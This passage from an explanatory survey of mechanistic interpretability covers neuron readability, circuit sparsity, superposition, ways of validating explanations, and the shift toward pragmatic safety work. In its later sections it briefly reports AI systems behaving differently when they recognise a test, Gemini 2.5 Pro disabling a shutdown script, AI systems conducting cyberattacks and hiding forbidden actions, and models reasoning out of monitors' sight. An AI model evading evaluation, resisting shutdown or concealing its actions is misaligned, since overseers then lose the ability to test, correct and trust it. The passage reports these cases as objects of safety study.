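SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. When the first reading is large and positive, the gate is open, and the second reading can make the activation $a$ strongly positive or negative. Positive and negative activations can be responses to different things, so researchers describe them separately and call them the neuron's poles.

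Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. Roughly 7% do two related jobs, and he can't yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

The 90% figure is rough, and Cammarata warns that it depends on how many weak activations the audit counts. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Cammarata's tools also made some neurons look more mixed than they were. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated things, but in many of those cases it was responding to signs that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. When he checked smaller samples more closely and counted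 only strong activations, about 97% of poles were free of arbitrary mixtures.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron's response spreads from one thing to something related, and from there to something else. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In another illustration, a neuron starts with yellow rapeseed flowers and, after several such steps, also responds to broccoli.

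When things share a neuron because of recursive generalization, there is a reason for each step in the grouping. Under superposition, many other groupings would have worked almost as well, so a researcher learns almost nothing from the one that the network happens to use.

However, a chain of sensible steps can connect almost any two concepts, so a plausible story about a neuron in a trained model is weak evidence. Watching the neuron during training gives much better evidence, because the original response should appear before the responses that developed from it. Cammarata says this pattern holds everywhere he has looked. It would also help to know how often people could invent an equally convincing chain between two concepts picked at random.

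Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Cammarata is a coauthor, and the whole team works at Goodfire. Each time a neuron fired, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, then grouped similar firings into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

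They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each one. A second model used these descriptions in three tests:

- It predicted whether a neuron would fire on a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternatives were random text.
- It simulated the neuron's activation on each token. Substituting these simulated values for strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
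- It wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy because random text rarely mentions anything close to Colorado. Passages about Utah or Denver would be a harder comparison. The simulation test is more convincing because the prediction has to be right for each token and restore the model's behavior. But the simulation test applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons also have most of their effect there, in roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of values.

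The choice of text used to test an explanation also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want to interpret models partly to anticipate harmful behavior in situations nobody has seen before. An explanation that works on familiar text might fail there. The post suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, on attempts to get around a model's safety training, and on artificial patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. These seem like good tests, especially for a neuron with a rare second mode that ordinary text might never trigger.

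### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron that fires in many different situations can still do the same thing each time, because it always adds its activation multiplied by one fixed vector to the residual stream. For this reason, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at that output vector as well as the inputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project in Anthropic's Fellows Program.

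They read the vectors with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find which concepts a model is ready to put into words. The lens averages, over many token positions, how small changes at one layer affect the model's later computation, and uses this average to translate a vector into words.

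One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the apostle John, credited with the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, so it is less polysemantic than those inputs suggest. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. The sign of its activation also matters, because its gate is open only when the activation is negative, so it always adds the reverse of its output vector.

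Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is fairly direct evidence against the kind of superposition seen in the toy network that computed absolute values. In that network, a shared neuron wrote to the outputs of both its features whenever it fired, and a second neuron cancelled the error. If language models often shared neurons this way, a neuron's output should frequently contain two unrelated concepts.

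The lens could still be missing some of them. It finds only concepts that a model can put into words, and a neuron might adjust something with no obvious name, such as how certain a prediction is. The lens is also noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average, and they describe an improved version that mostly discards those gradients.

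Shone and Dunlap tested two other common objections to reading individual neurons. One is that layers might represent the same concept differently, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. When they moved a neuron's output to another layer, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The other is that models spread each fact over many neurons. They did usually have to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

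In Shone and Dunlap's second post, neurons chosen by their inputs and outputs detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did. Both uses can work even if some neurons are unreadable, as long as there are enough readable ones to choose from.

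### How many neurons a prediction needs

A model could have readable neurons and still be impossible to follow if hundreds of thousands of them mattered at once. The studies report very different numbers of neurons that matter, mostly because they use different criteria.

The smallest numbers come from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at Transluce and Stanford, gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". They paired each opening with a version that had a singular subject. To find the neurons responsible, they multiplied the difference in a neuron's activation between the two versions by the gradient of the model's preference for the correct verb.

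They then kept only the highest-scoring neurons and replaced the others' activations with their averages. If $m$ is the logit of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate neuron set to its average. Suppose the full model prefers "have" by 4.0, the fully averaged model has no preference, and the circuit alone prefers "have" by 3.8. The faithfulness is then 0.95. A second score, called completeness, applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit, so a perfect circuit scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

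About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both, in a model with roughly 459,000 neurons at each token position. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons were as small and as faithful as those from sparse autoencoders, and additional tests on two Gemma 2 models supported this finding.

Two changes in method explain most of the difference from earlier work. Some of the earlier evidence against neurons came from comparing sparse autoencoders with the MLP layer's output, which sums the neurons' contributions, instead of with the neurons' own activations. That output consists of residual stream coordinates, which the architecture gives no special role. Switching to the neurons' activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also used a better way to compute the gradients, which treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers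 for the sentence being analyzed. It needed one backward pass, while the older method needed ten in their setup.

They also studied questions that require working out which state a city is in and then naming that state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing these neurons changed the model's answer.

Tigges and colleagues measured how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs to preserve its predictions on text in general, a much harder test than one choice between verbs. In this mixture-of-experts model, each block contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that would lower the typical probability of the correct token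 by about 6%, from 0.135 to 0.128.

inneratom-ai replied in late November that one model can't show how this changes with size. In the post's tests, which used the same 2.9% limit, the falling share and rising number of neurons in Gemma 3 turned out to be typical. The number per token went up with size in every family of ordinary (dense) models.

| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
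|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A fixed percentage is a slightly stricter limit for larger models because their loss is lower to begin with, but that probably can't explain a twentyfold increase. Across the Gemma 3 models, the total number of neurons grew 36-fold while the required share fell by less than half, so the required number rose steeply.

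inneratom-ai also questions how well the Goodfire result represents even the model it came from. The model has a shared expert, which runs on every token whatever the router chooses, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If the count includes the shared expert's neurons, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings the figure down to 12% for the same increase in loss. This still leaves most neurons unneeded, but it's a noticeably larger share.

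A second problem is that an expert's neurons process only the tokens the router sends, so they can look selective simply because they see a narrow range of tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping with one from k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar items. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. The post doesn't report this check for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the objection may not apply there.

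The figures of 200 and 286,000 are compatible because they measure different things. The 200 neurons account for a single contrast, "have" against "has", while every other neuron stays at its average and the attention heads keep working. The 286,000 neurons preserve the model's whole prediction on each token when the other neurons are set to zero. An auditor who wants to know why a model gave one answer may need only a few hundred neurons. A complete account of how a large model predicts text looks far from achievable using single neurons, even if each one has a clear description.

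### What counts as one concept

Any percentage of readable neurons also depends on how finely researchers divide up concepts. The "John" neuron represents one concept if researchers count the name, and two if they separately count the person and the program it can refer to. Tigges and colleagues avoid part of this problem by grouping a neuron's activations by their role in the network, treating similarity of meaning as secondary. Cammarata thinks the exact count matters much less than why concepts share a neuron.

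The problem also affects the case for superposition. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* measured how much of the apparent mixing in neurons comes from repeated words. It used 407 words with several meanings and compared pairs of sentences that shared the word, the meaning, both or neither. In all nine models tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, neuron activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings (an average similarity of 0.117 in LLaMA-2-70B) than for different words with the same meaning (0.076).

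The size of the effect is

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\text{same word only} - \text{same meaning only}}{\text{both the same} - \text{neither the same}}$$

where each term is an average similarity. A positive value means that sharing a word contributes more than sharing a meaning. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 to 0.29 from the first layers to the last, as one would expect if the model gradually works out which meaning applies.

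Among neurons that a standard score flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word form. This figure covers only inputs containing words with several meanings, so it doesn't show that the score is wrong about most neurons. When *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* corrected the score in GPT-2, only 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons lost the label. The correction is deliberately conservative, so the true share could be higher, but repeated words don't seem to explain most polysemantic neurons. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, since 18% to 36% of their active features responded to both meanings of a word.

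inneratom-ai plans a labeling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure. It would be most informative if it fixed the definition of one concept in advance and had raters judge neurons, autoencoder latents and random directions without knowing which was which.

### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Readable neurons wouldn't rule out superposition elsewhere in a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a transformer working near full capacity, but not in its MLP neurons. One reason is that information in the stream needs more compression. A model with 12 layers and a stream of 768 numbers has 36,864 neurons, but all its layers have to pass information through the same 768 numbers.

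Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into simpler parts, provides some empirical support. It found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there were neurons, so the parts in those layers may not need to share neurons.

This contradicts the earlier suggestion, based on limits to computing in superposition, that models should be under more pressure to share neurons than to share space in the stream. That suggestion makes sense if a model needs about as many computations as it has stored features. If most features pass through a layer unused, Linsefors could be right. Arora and colleagues found much smaller circuits when they used neuron activations. This is consistent with Linsefors's view but not conclusive, because a simple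 rotation of the stream could produce the same difference without any superposition.

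## What mechanistic interpretability sets out to recover

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a network's neurons work together to produce a prediction. Even a perfect label for every neuron would leave this out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers from many of the field's main groups, describes the aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities.

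Researchers use a trained network's weights and activations to try to explain its algorithm in a way that people can understand and that correctly identifies what causes its outputs. A full list of a transformer's matrix multiplications gets the causes right, but nobody can understand it. "The model completes well-known phrases" is easy to understand, but it describes the model's behavior rather than its algorithm. An explanation of a circuit can describe an algorithm clearly and still be wrong if the model computes its answers another way.

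An account can cover the whole model or a single behavior, such as closing a quotation mark. Most published results cover a single behavior.

### What saliency maps, probes and written reasoning leave out

Researchers use other explanation methods to answer different questions about models. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, illustrate this with CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match pictures with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone.

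A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affect the output, often by computing how sensitive the output is to small changes in each pixel or token. For the labeled apple, it would correctly highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relies on the label more than the fruit. Researchers later found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This explains the mistake and predicts that other labels will cause similar ones.

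Saliency maps can also mislead people about the model itself. Julius Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some popular methods produced nearly the same map after a network's trained weights were replaced with random ones. LIME, another well-known method, fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for slight variations on one input. It can show which features mattered for one decision, but Kästner and Crook point out that it doesn't show how the network's internal structure turns inputs into outputs.

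A successful probe shows that the network's internal activations contain some information, but the model may not use it, as Ma and Rui found with the rhyme information at the line break in Qwen3-32B.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before answering, and people can read it. OpenAI considers this immediately useful because the written reasoning seems to be informative about behavior such as deception, but it calls relying entirely on that reasoning a brittle strategy. The network produces this text, so a full explanation would have to cover how it does so. Models can also leave steps out. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

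### The comparison with a compiled program

In a 2022 essay, Chris Olah developed Elhage and colleagues' comparison with a compiled program. A network's weights correspond to the compiled program, its architecture to the processor that runs it, its activations to the computer's memory, and its features to the program's variables.

Everyday interpretability work closely resembles reverse engineering a program. In both cases, an engineer has an exact copy of the object, can run it on any input, and can stop it partway through to read or change a value, but has no helpful names for its parts. Someone reverse engineering a program might find out what a memory location holds by watching when it changes, then overwrite it and see what happens. Interpretability researchers do much the same with activations.

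The comparison with a computer program fits less well for finding the variables. A program normally keeps a variable at a definite address, while a feature in a transformer can be spread across every number in the residual stream. Programs also branch, so an engineer studying one input can ignore the code that didn't run. A dense transformer multiplies by nearly all its weights for every token, so a researcher has to work out which of those multiplications mattered.

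A transformer's learned computation never had source code, so a readable version of it may not exist. A large model might combine a few compact algorithms with a huge number of special cases, and then no short program would reproduce it.

Success is also harder to define for a network. An engineer can recompile the recovered source code and check that it gives the same outputs. An account of a network usually matches it only approximately, so researchers have to decide how large an error is acceptable. But unlike most reverse engineers, they can compute how sensitive the output is to every activation at once, and they can often study saved copies of the network from earlier in training.

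### Networks as mechanisms to discover

Kästner and Crook argue that once AI systems are complex enough, researchers should investigate them as they would organisms, even though people built them. In this view, explaining a behavior means describing its mechanism, the set of parts whose organized activities produce it. Training creates this organization, so researchers have to discover it. The parts can be neurons, circuits, or patterns spread over many neurons.

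Life scientists have well-tested ways to find such parts. They look for patterns, break a function into simpler ones, locate these in the body, and check their ideas by damaging or stimulating the parts. Kästner and Crook contrast this coordinated work with what they call the divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers choose a separate explanation method for each situation. Combining the results of many such methods wouldn't reveal how the whole system works.

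Kästner and Crook base their case largely on safety. Developers need to anticipate what a system will do in untested situations, and there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Knowing how the system's parts work together can help them predict how it will respond to new inputs. Kästner and Crook also cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to understand its capacities and limitations and be able to intervene.

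This is a good argument for looking for mechanisms, but it gives weaker support to Kästner and Crook's view that safety requires understanding the whole mechanism. Ordinary testing hadn't revealed CLIP's vulnerability to labels, yet finding a few neurons was enough to explain it. Doctors also relied on partial knowledge when they used aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Kästner and Crook accept that their approach takes much more time and labor than applying a ready-made method, and that opacity depends on what a person needs to know.

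### Decompose, describe, validate

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps. Researchers first decompose the network into parts, then describe what each part does, and finally validate the descriptions. (Some researchers work in the opposite direction, starting with a concept and looking for the parts that represent it.)

The choice of parts affects the rest of the analysis. Layers, heads and neurons are convenient because the architecture already separates them, but training does not necessarily give each one a single job, and it may spread a job over several of them. Sharkey and colleagues considered neurons and heads poor units for this reason, though they wrote before the 2026 studies that found most neurons fairly readable. They were also dissatisfied with sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct activations with some error. Each autoencoder's dictionary of features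 also describes the activations at only one place in the network, so researchers still have to work out how the weights compute one layer's features from those of the layer before.

A complete description of a part covers what activates it and how it affects later parts. For example, the inputs that activate the "John" neuron in Llama look like an arbitrary mixture until the description includes the neuron's output.

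Validation can fail because the description is wrong or because the researchers divided the network badly. Suppose a feature is spread over ten neurons, and a researcher describes one of them as detecting French. The description may predict the neuron's activations poorly however carefully the researcher words it, because the neuron isn't a natural unit. The remedy is to divide the network differently, so in practice researchers repeat the three steps.

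### Four ways to test a description

Researchers can test whether a circuit is sufficient for a behavior by removing the rest of the model and checking whether the behavior survives, and whether it is necessary by removing the circuit and checking whether the behavior disappears. A circuit can easily pass one test and fail the other. OpenAI reported that a small circuit for closing quotation marks in Python code passed both.

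Imagine a small model that reads a sentence and decides whether to end it with a question mark or a period. Neuron A has an activation of 1 if the sentence starts with a question word such as "where", and otherwise 0. Neuron B has an activation of 1 if a helping verb comes before its subject, as in "did they", and otherwise 0. The logit for the question mark minus the logit for the period is

$$m = 4\,\min(1, A + B) - 2$$

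so the model chooses a question mark if either neuron is active. A researcher claims that neuron A is the whole circuit.

| Sentence | A | B | Score $m$, full model | Score with B set to 0 | Score with A set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did they go | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| They went home | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Did they go home | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Where they went is a secret | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

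Suppose the researcher uses only the first two sentences. Removing neuron B doesn't change the scores, so A counts as sufficient. Removing A doesn't change them either, because B does the same job on these sentences, so A doesn't count as necessary. If the model instead chose a question mark only when both neurons were active, removing either one would destroy the behavior, so each neuron would be necessary but neither would be sufficient.

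Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2023 that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, a later layer often partly compensated. A small drop in performance after a part is removed is therefore weak evidence that the part was unimportant.

The last two sentences in the table test predictions on new inputs. If A were the whole circuit, "Did they go home" would get a period, but the model gives it a question mark. The researcher's account does correctly predict that "Where they went is a secret" gets a question mark. The punctuation is wrong, but the prediction counts in the account's favor because the account has to match what the model does, including its mistakes.

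Predictions are most informative when they are hard to make without the explanation. testingthewaters suggests asking whether people learn more about the model's behavior from an interpretation than from reading the prompt. An interpretation that predicts the model will answer an English question in English would fail this test, even though the prediction is nearly always right.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, treats an explanation as a set of claims about which activations are interchangeable. If a neuron doesn't matter, researchers should be able to replace its activation with one from any other text without changing the model's predictions. If another neuron matters only because it detects question words, they should be able to replace its activation with one from any text that also starts with a question word.

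Suppose half the texts resemble "Where did they go" and half resemble "They went home". The full model gives the right punctuation mark a probability of 0.88, for a loss of 0.13. Scrubbing takes B's activation from a random text, so for half the statements B is now 1 and the model predicts a question mark. The average loss rises to 0.63. Giving each text the prediction from a random text would result in a loss of 1.13, so the explanation recovers only half of the difference between random and normal performance. An explanation that included both neurons would recover all of it.

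Scrubbing exposed the mistake using only the two kinds of sentence on which A had passed the sufficiency test. The earlier test hid B's influence because it set B to 0, which is also B's normal value for a statement. Setting B to its average of 0.5 would have revealed part of the problem, since the score for "They went home" would have risen to 0. The result of an ablation can therefore depend on the value that replaces the missing activation.

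Causal scrubbing also has weaknesses. It tests an explanation only on the texts researchers sample, and errors in the explanation can cancel out when the loss is averaged. It also doesn't detect unnecessary detail in an explanation. An explanation under which no two activations are interchangeable passes perfectly, because scrubbing then changes nothing.

### When several explanations pass

On the first two sentences, a researcher who claimed that neuron B was the whole circuit would have exactly as much evidence as one who claimed it was neuron A. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how common such ties are and whether the field's own criteria guarantee a unique explanation for a given behavior, a property statisticians call identifiability. This question is separate from the earlier point that the loss doesn't determine how a network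 works, because here the network is already fixed.

Méloux and colleagues trained networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false. The networks were small enough to list and test every candidate explanation. The team examined two strategies. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the behavior and then interpret it. The other is to start with a possible algorithm and look for parts of the network that play the role of its variables. To check such a match, researchers replace a part's activation with the one it has on a different input and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

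Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behavior, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the swapping test on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

A network that computes "exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true" shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it needs only two neurons:

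$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2$$

In an arithmetic interpretation, $h_1$ counts the true inputs, and the network subtracts 2 if both are true. In a logical interpretation, $h_1$ stands for "at least one", $h_2$ stands for "both", and the output is "at least one but not both". The two interpretations give the right answer for all four input combinations. If any positive output counts as true, they also agree after every swap of a neuron's activation.

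These two interpretations can both be correct, just as a thermostat can be described by its voltages or by its rules. If one person says neuron A is the whole circuit and another says neuron B is, they can't both be right, but an account that includes both neurons resolves their disagreement. The results are therefore more worrying if more of the competing explanations are incompatible. For safety, the most important cases are those where two explanations agree on every test so far but predict different behavior in a new situation.

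Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that researchers don't need a unique explanation as long as it lets them predict and control the model. They suggest that if understanding does require uniqueness, the field needs stricter standards. They point to a framework that requires an explanation to pass several complementary tests.

The tiny networks show that passing the usual tests doesn't prove an explanation is the only one, but it's hard to tell whether ties are more or less common in large models. A Boolean function of two variables has only four possible inputs, so competing explanations have few chances to differ. Language has endless new inputs, like the last two sentences in the table, which could separate explanations that tie at first. But a language model also has vastly more possible circuits, and nobody can list them all.

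Researchers can also make ties more common by allowing too many ways to map an algorithm's variables to activations. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if this mapping is unrestricted. In one experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm for a language task to models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. A flexible enough mapping can itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Requiring simple mappings, such as single directions, rules out these matches, but it also assumes that the model represents things simply.

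### How much to aim for

OpenAI's sparse-circuits team still describes the goal as completely reverse engineering a model's computations. It acknowledged in November 2025 that this work had so far been less immediately useful than reading a model's written reasoning. It argues for continuing because an explanation at the most detailed level depends on fewer assumptions and so can justify more confidence. The team tries to make reverse engineering easier by training models with few connections, and called this "a very ambitious bet".

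Less than three weeks later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues argue that the field's useful results came from very incomplete understanding, while near-complete accounts still seem far out of reach. They also think very powerful AI may arrive fairly soon, so they favor work that can help in time. Nanda had already said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

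The DeepMind team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them and mostly measured how accurately a dictionary could rebuild activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew whether a smaller error meant a better understanding of the model. The team learned more when it tested the autoencoders on specific tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on their features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Nanda and colleagues still find autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

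They now recommend choosing a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a real safety goal. In their main example, Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%, partly because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

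Nanda and colleagues also recommend trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve a model's internals. They studied Gemini 2.5 Pro in a test where it sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its math problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to state that the shutdown came first, it always complied, and they ended the investigation there. They accept that this broader program is no longer really mechanistic interpretability.

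The announcement drew criticism from both sides. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that major discoveries usually come from curiosity and that nobody can plan their benefits. He suggested that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Dan Hendrycks, who had been skeptical of the field for years, thought the outcome was entirely foreseeable and that the field had given one approach too much weight. Another commenter replied to Ngo that most progress comes from small improvements.

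Nanda and colleagues had anticipated Ngo's objection and conceded that it might be right. They disagree among themselves about how much open-ended research to do, and they want some of the field to continue it. But they think most researchers already find open-ended work more appealing, so the next person to choose a project should probably choose a practical one. Their safeguard is a time limit, under which researchers explore freely for a couple of weeks and then try to show that their findings help with some task.

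*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 reply, argues that this scoring works against understanding. Interpretability methods take extra effort but are compared with methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, so researchers keep whichever scores best on the task and drop work that might have explained more. The reply adds that tools for translating activations into sentences can produce descriptions of thoughts the model never had. The criticism of scoring is fair for tasks such as detecting harmful text, which a classifier can do without explaining anything. It applies less to another task that Nanda and colleagues recommend, in which one team trains a hidden goal into a model and another team, which doesn't know the goal, tries to find it.

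Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change in December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus on breaking models into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic science. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text looked more promising. Monitors built on such tools already run in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

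Anthropic also had more urgent work because Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also expects written reasoning to reveal less as models improve, and notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's team had used the same worry to argue for complete reverse engineering, but Lindsey concludes that monitors that read activations are needed now, even if they are imperfect.

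Cammarata, by contrast, became more optimistic in 2026. If neurons are already readable, he argues, researchers can have many AI agents run experiments on the model. This would make decomposition much easier, but the resulting account would still be long because a large model needs so many neurons for each token.

Completeness matters most when someone wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous property. Finding one direction for test recognition was enough to prove that Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score was misleading. It couldn't prove that 8% was the true rate, because Lindsey's team had only partly suppressed the recognition and the model may have had other ways to detect a test. Ruling out a hidden goal would require either an account of everything in the model that could influence its behavior or a good reason to think the unexplained part is harmless.

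## Learned algorithms recovered by hand

Researchers have worked out in detail how some small networks, and small parts of larger ones, perform particular tasks. These cases are the best guide to what an explanation of a language model would contain, and they show several reasons why it might not resemble a program written by a person.

### Induction heads

If a text contains "A B" and "A" comes up again, induction heads lead the model to predict "B". A programmer would write this as a loop that searches backward for the previous "A" and returns the token after it.

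A single attention head can't find a match at one position and then read the next position. Transformers solve this with two heads in different layers, the first of which shifts the information. For example, the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* mentions "The Dursleys" several times, and a model may split the name into "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose the model has just read "The D urs" for the second time.

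1. At the first "leys", a head in an earlier layer (a previous-token head) attended one place back and copied "urs" into the residual stream. That position now records both that its token is "leys" and that "urs" came before it.
2. At the new "urs", a head in a later layer (the induction head) produces a query that lines up with the keys of positions that follow an "urs". It therefore attends to the earlier "leys".
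3. The output-value half of the induction head copies "leys" to the current position, which raises the logit for "leys".

The matching in step 2 depends on the weights of both heads. If the previous-token head puts all its attention one place back, the induction head's score for position $j$ includes the term

$$(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K W'_O W'_V\, x_{j-1})$$

where $x_i$ is the vector at the current position and the primes mark the previous-token head's matrices. This term is large when the current token is the same as the one before position $j$. No single matrix in the model contains the comparison, so researchers have to multiply four of them together to see it. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in attention-only models with two layers but not in models with one, where no earlier head can put the previous token into the key.

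### How much of in-context learning they explain

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they have more context. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads account for most of this improvement, which they called in-context learning. They followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens.

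In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed about the same. At 0.4, the typical probability of the correct token is about 50% higher at the 500th token than at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. The one-layer model never developed them and never got much better at using context. As expected, the models with induction heads became better at completing repeats of "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

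Two experiments tested whether the heads caused the improvement. In the first, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. This lets a single head perform induction by itself, and one-layer models with this change learned to use context. In the second, removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

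This is strong evidence for small models. For the largest models, Olsson and colleagues had no ablations and as few as 15 snapshots from training. They also noted that the jump might mark the point when a model first learns to combine layers, which would make many other mechanisms possible too.

Later work narrowed the claim. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared types of attention head in 12 language models and found that, especially in larger models, learning a task from a few examples depends mainly on heads that represent the task itself rather than on induction heads. Many of these task heads had been induction heads earlier in training. The timing of the jump also varies. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that longer contexts slow the emergence of induction heads.

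### Adding on a circle

Induction heads do roughly what a programmer would do, with one extra step. The most complete explanation of a trained network describes a much stranger method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. A programmer would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the result was 113 or more. That method isn't obvious for the network, because it receives each number as one of 113 separate tokens and nothing indicates that 61 comes after 60.

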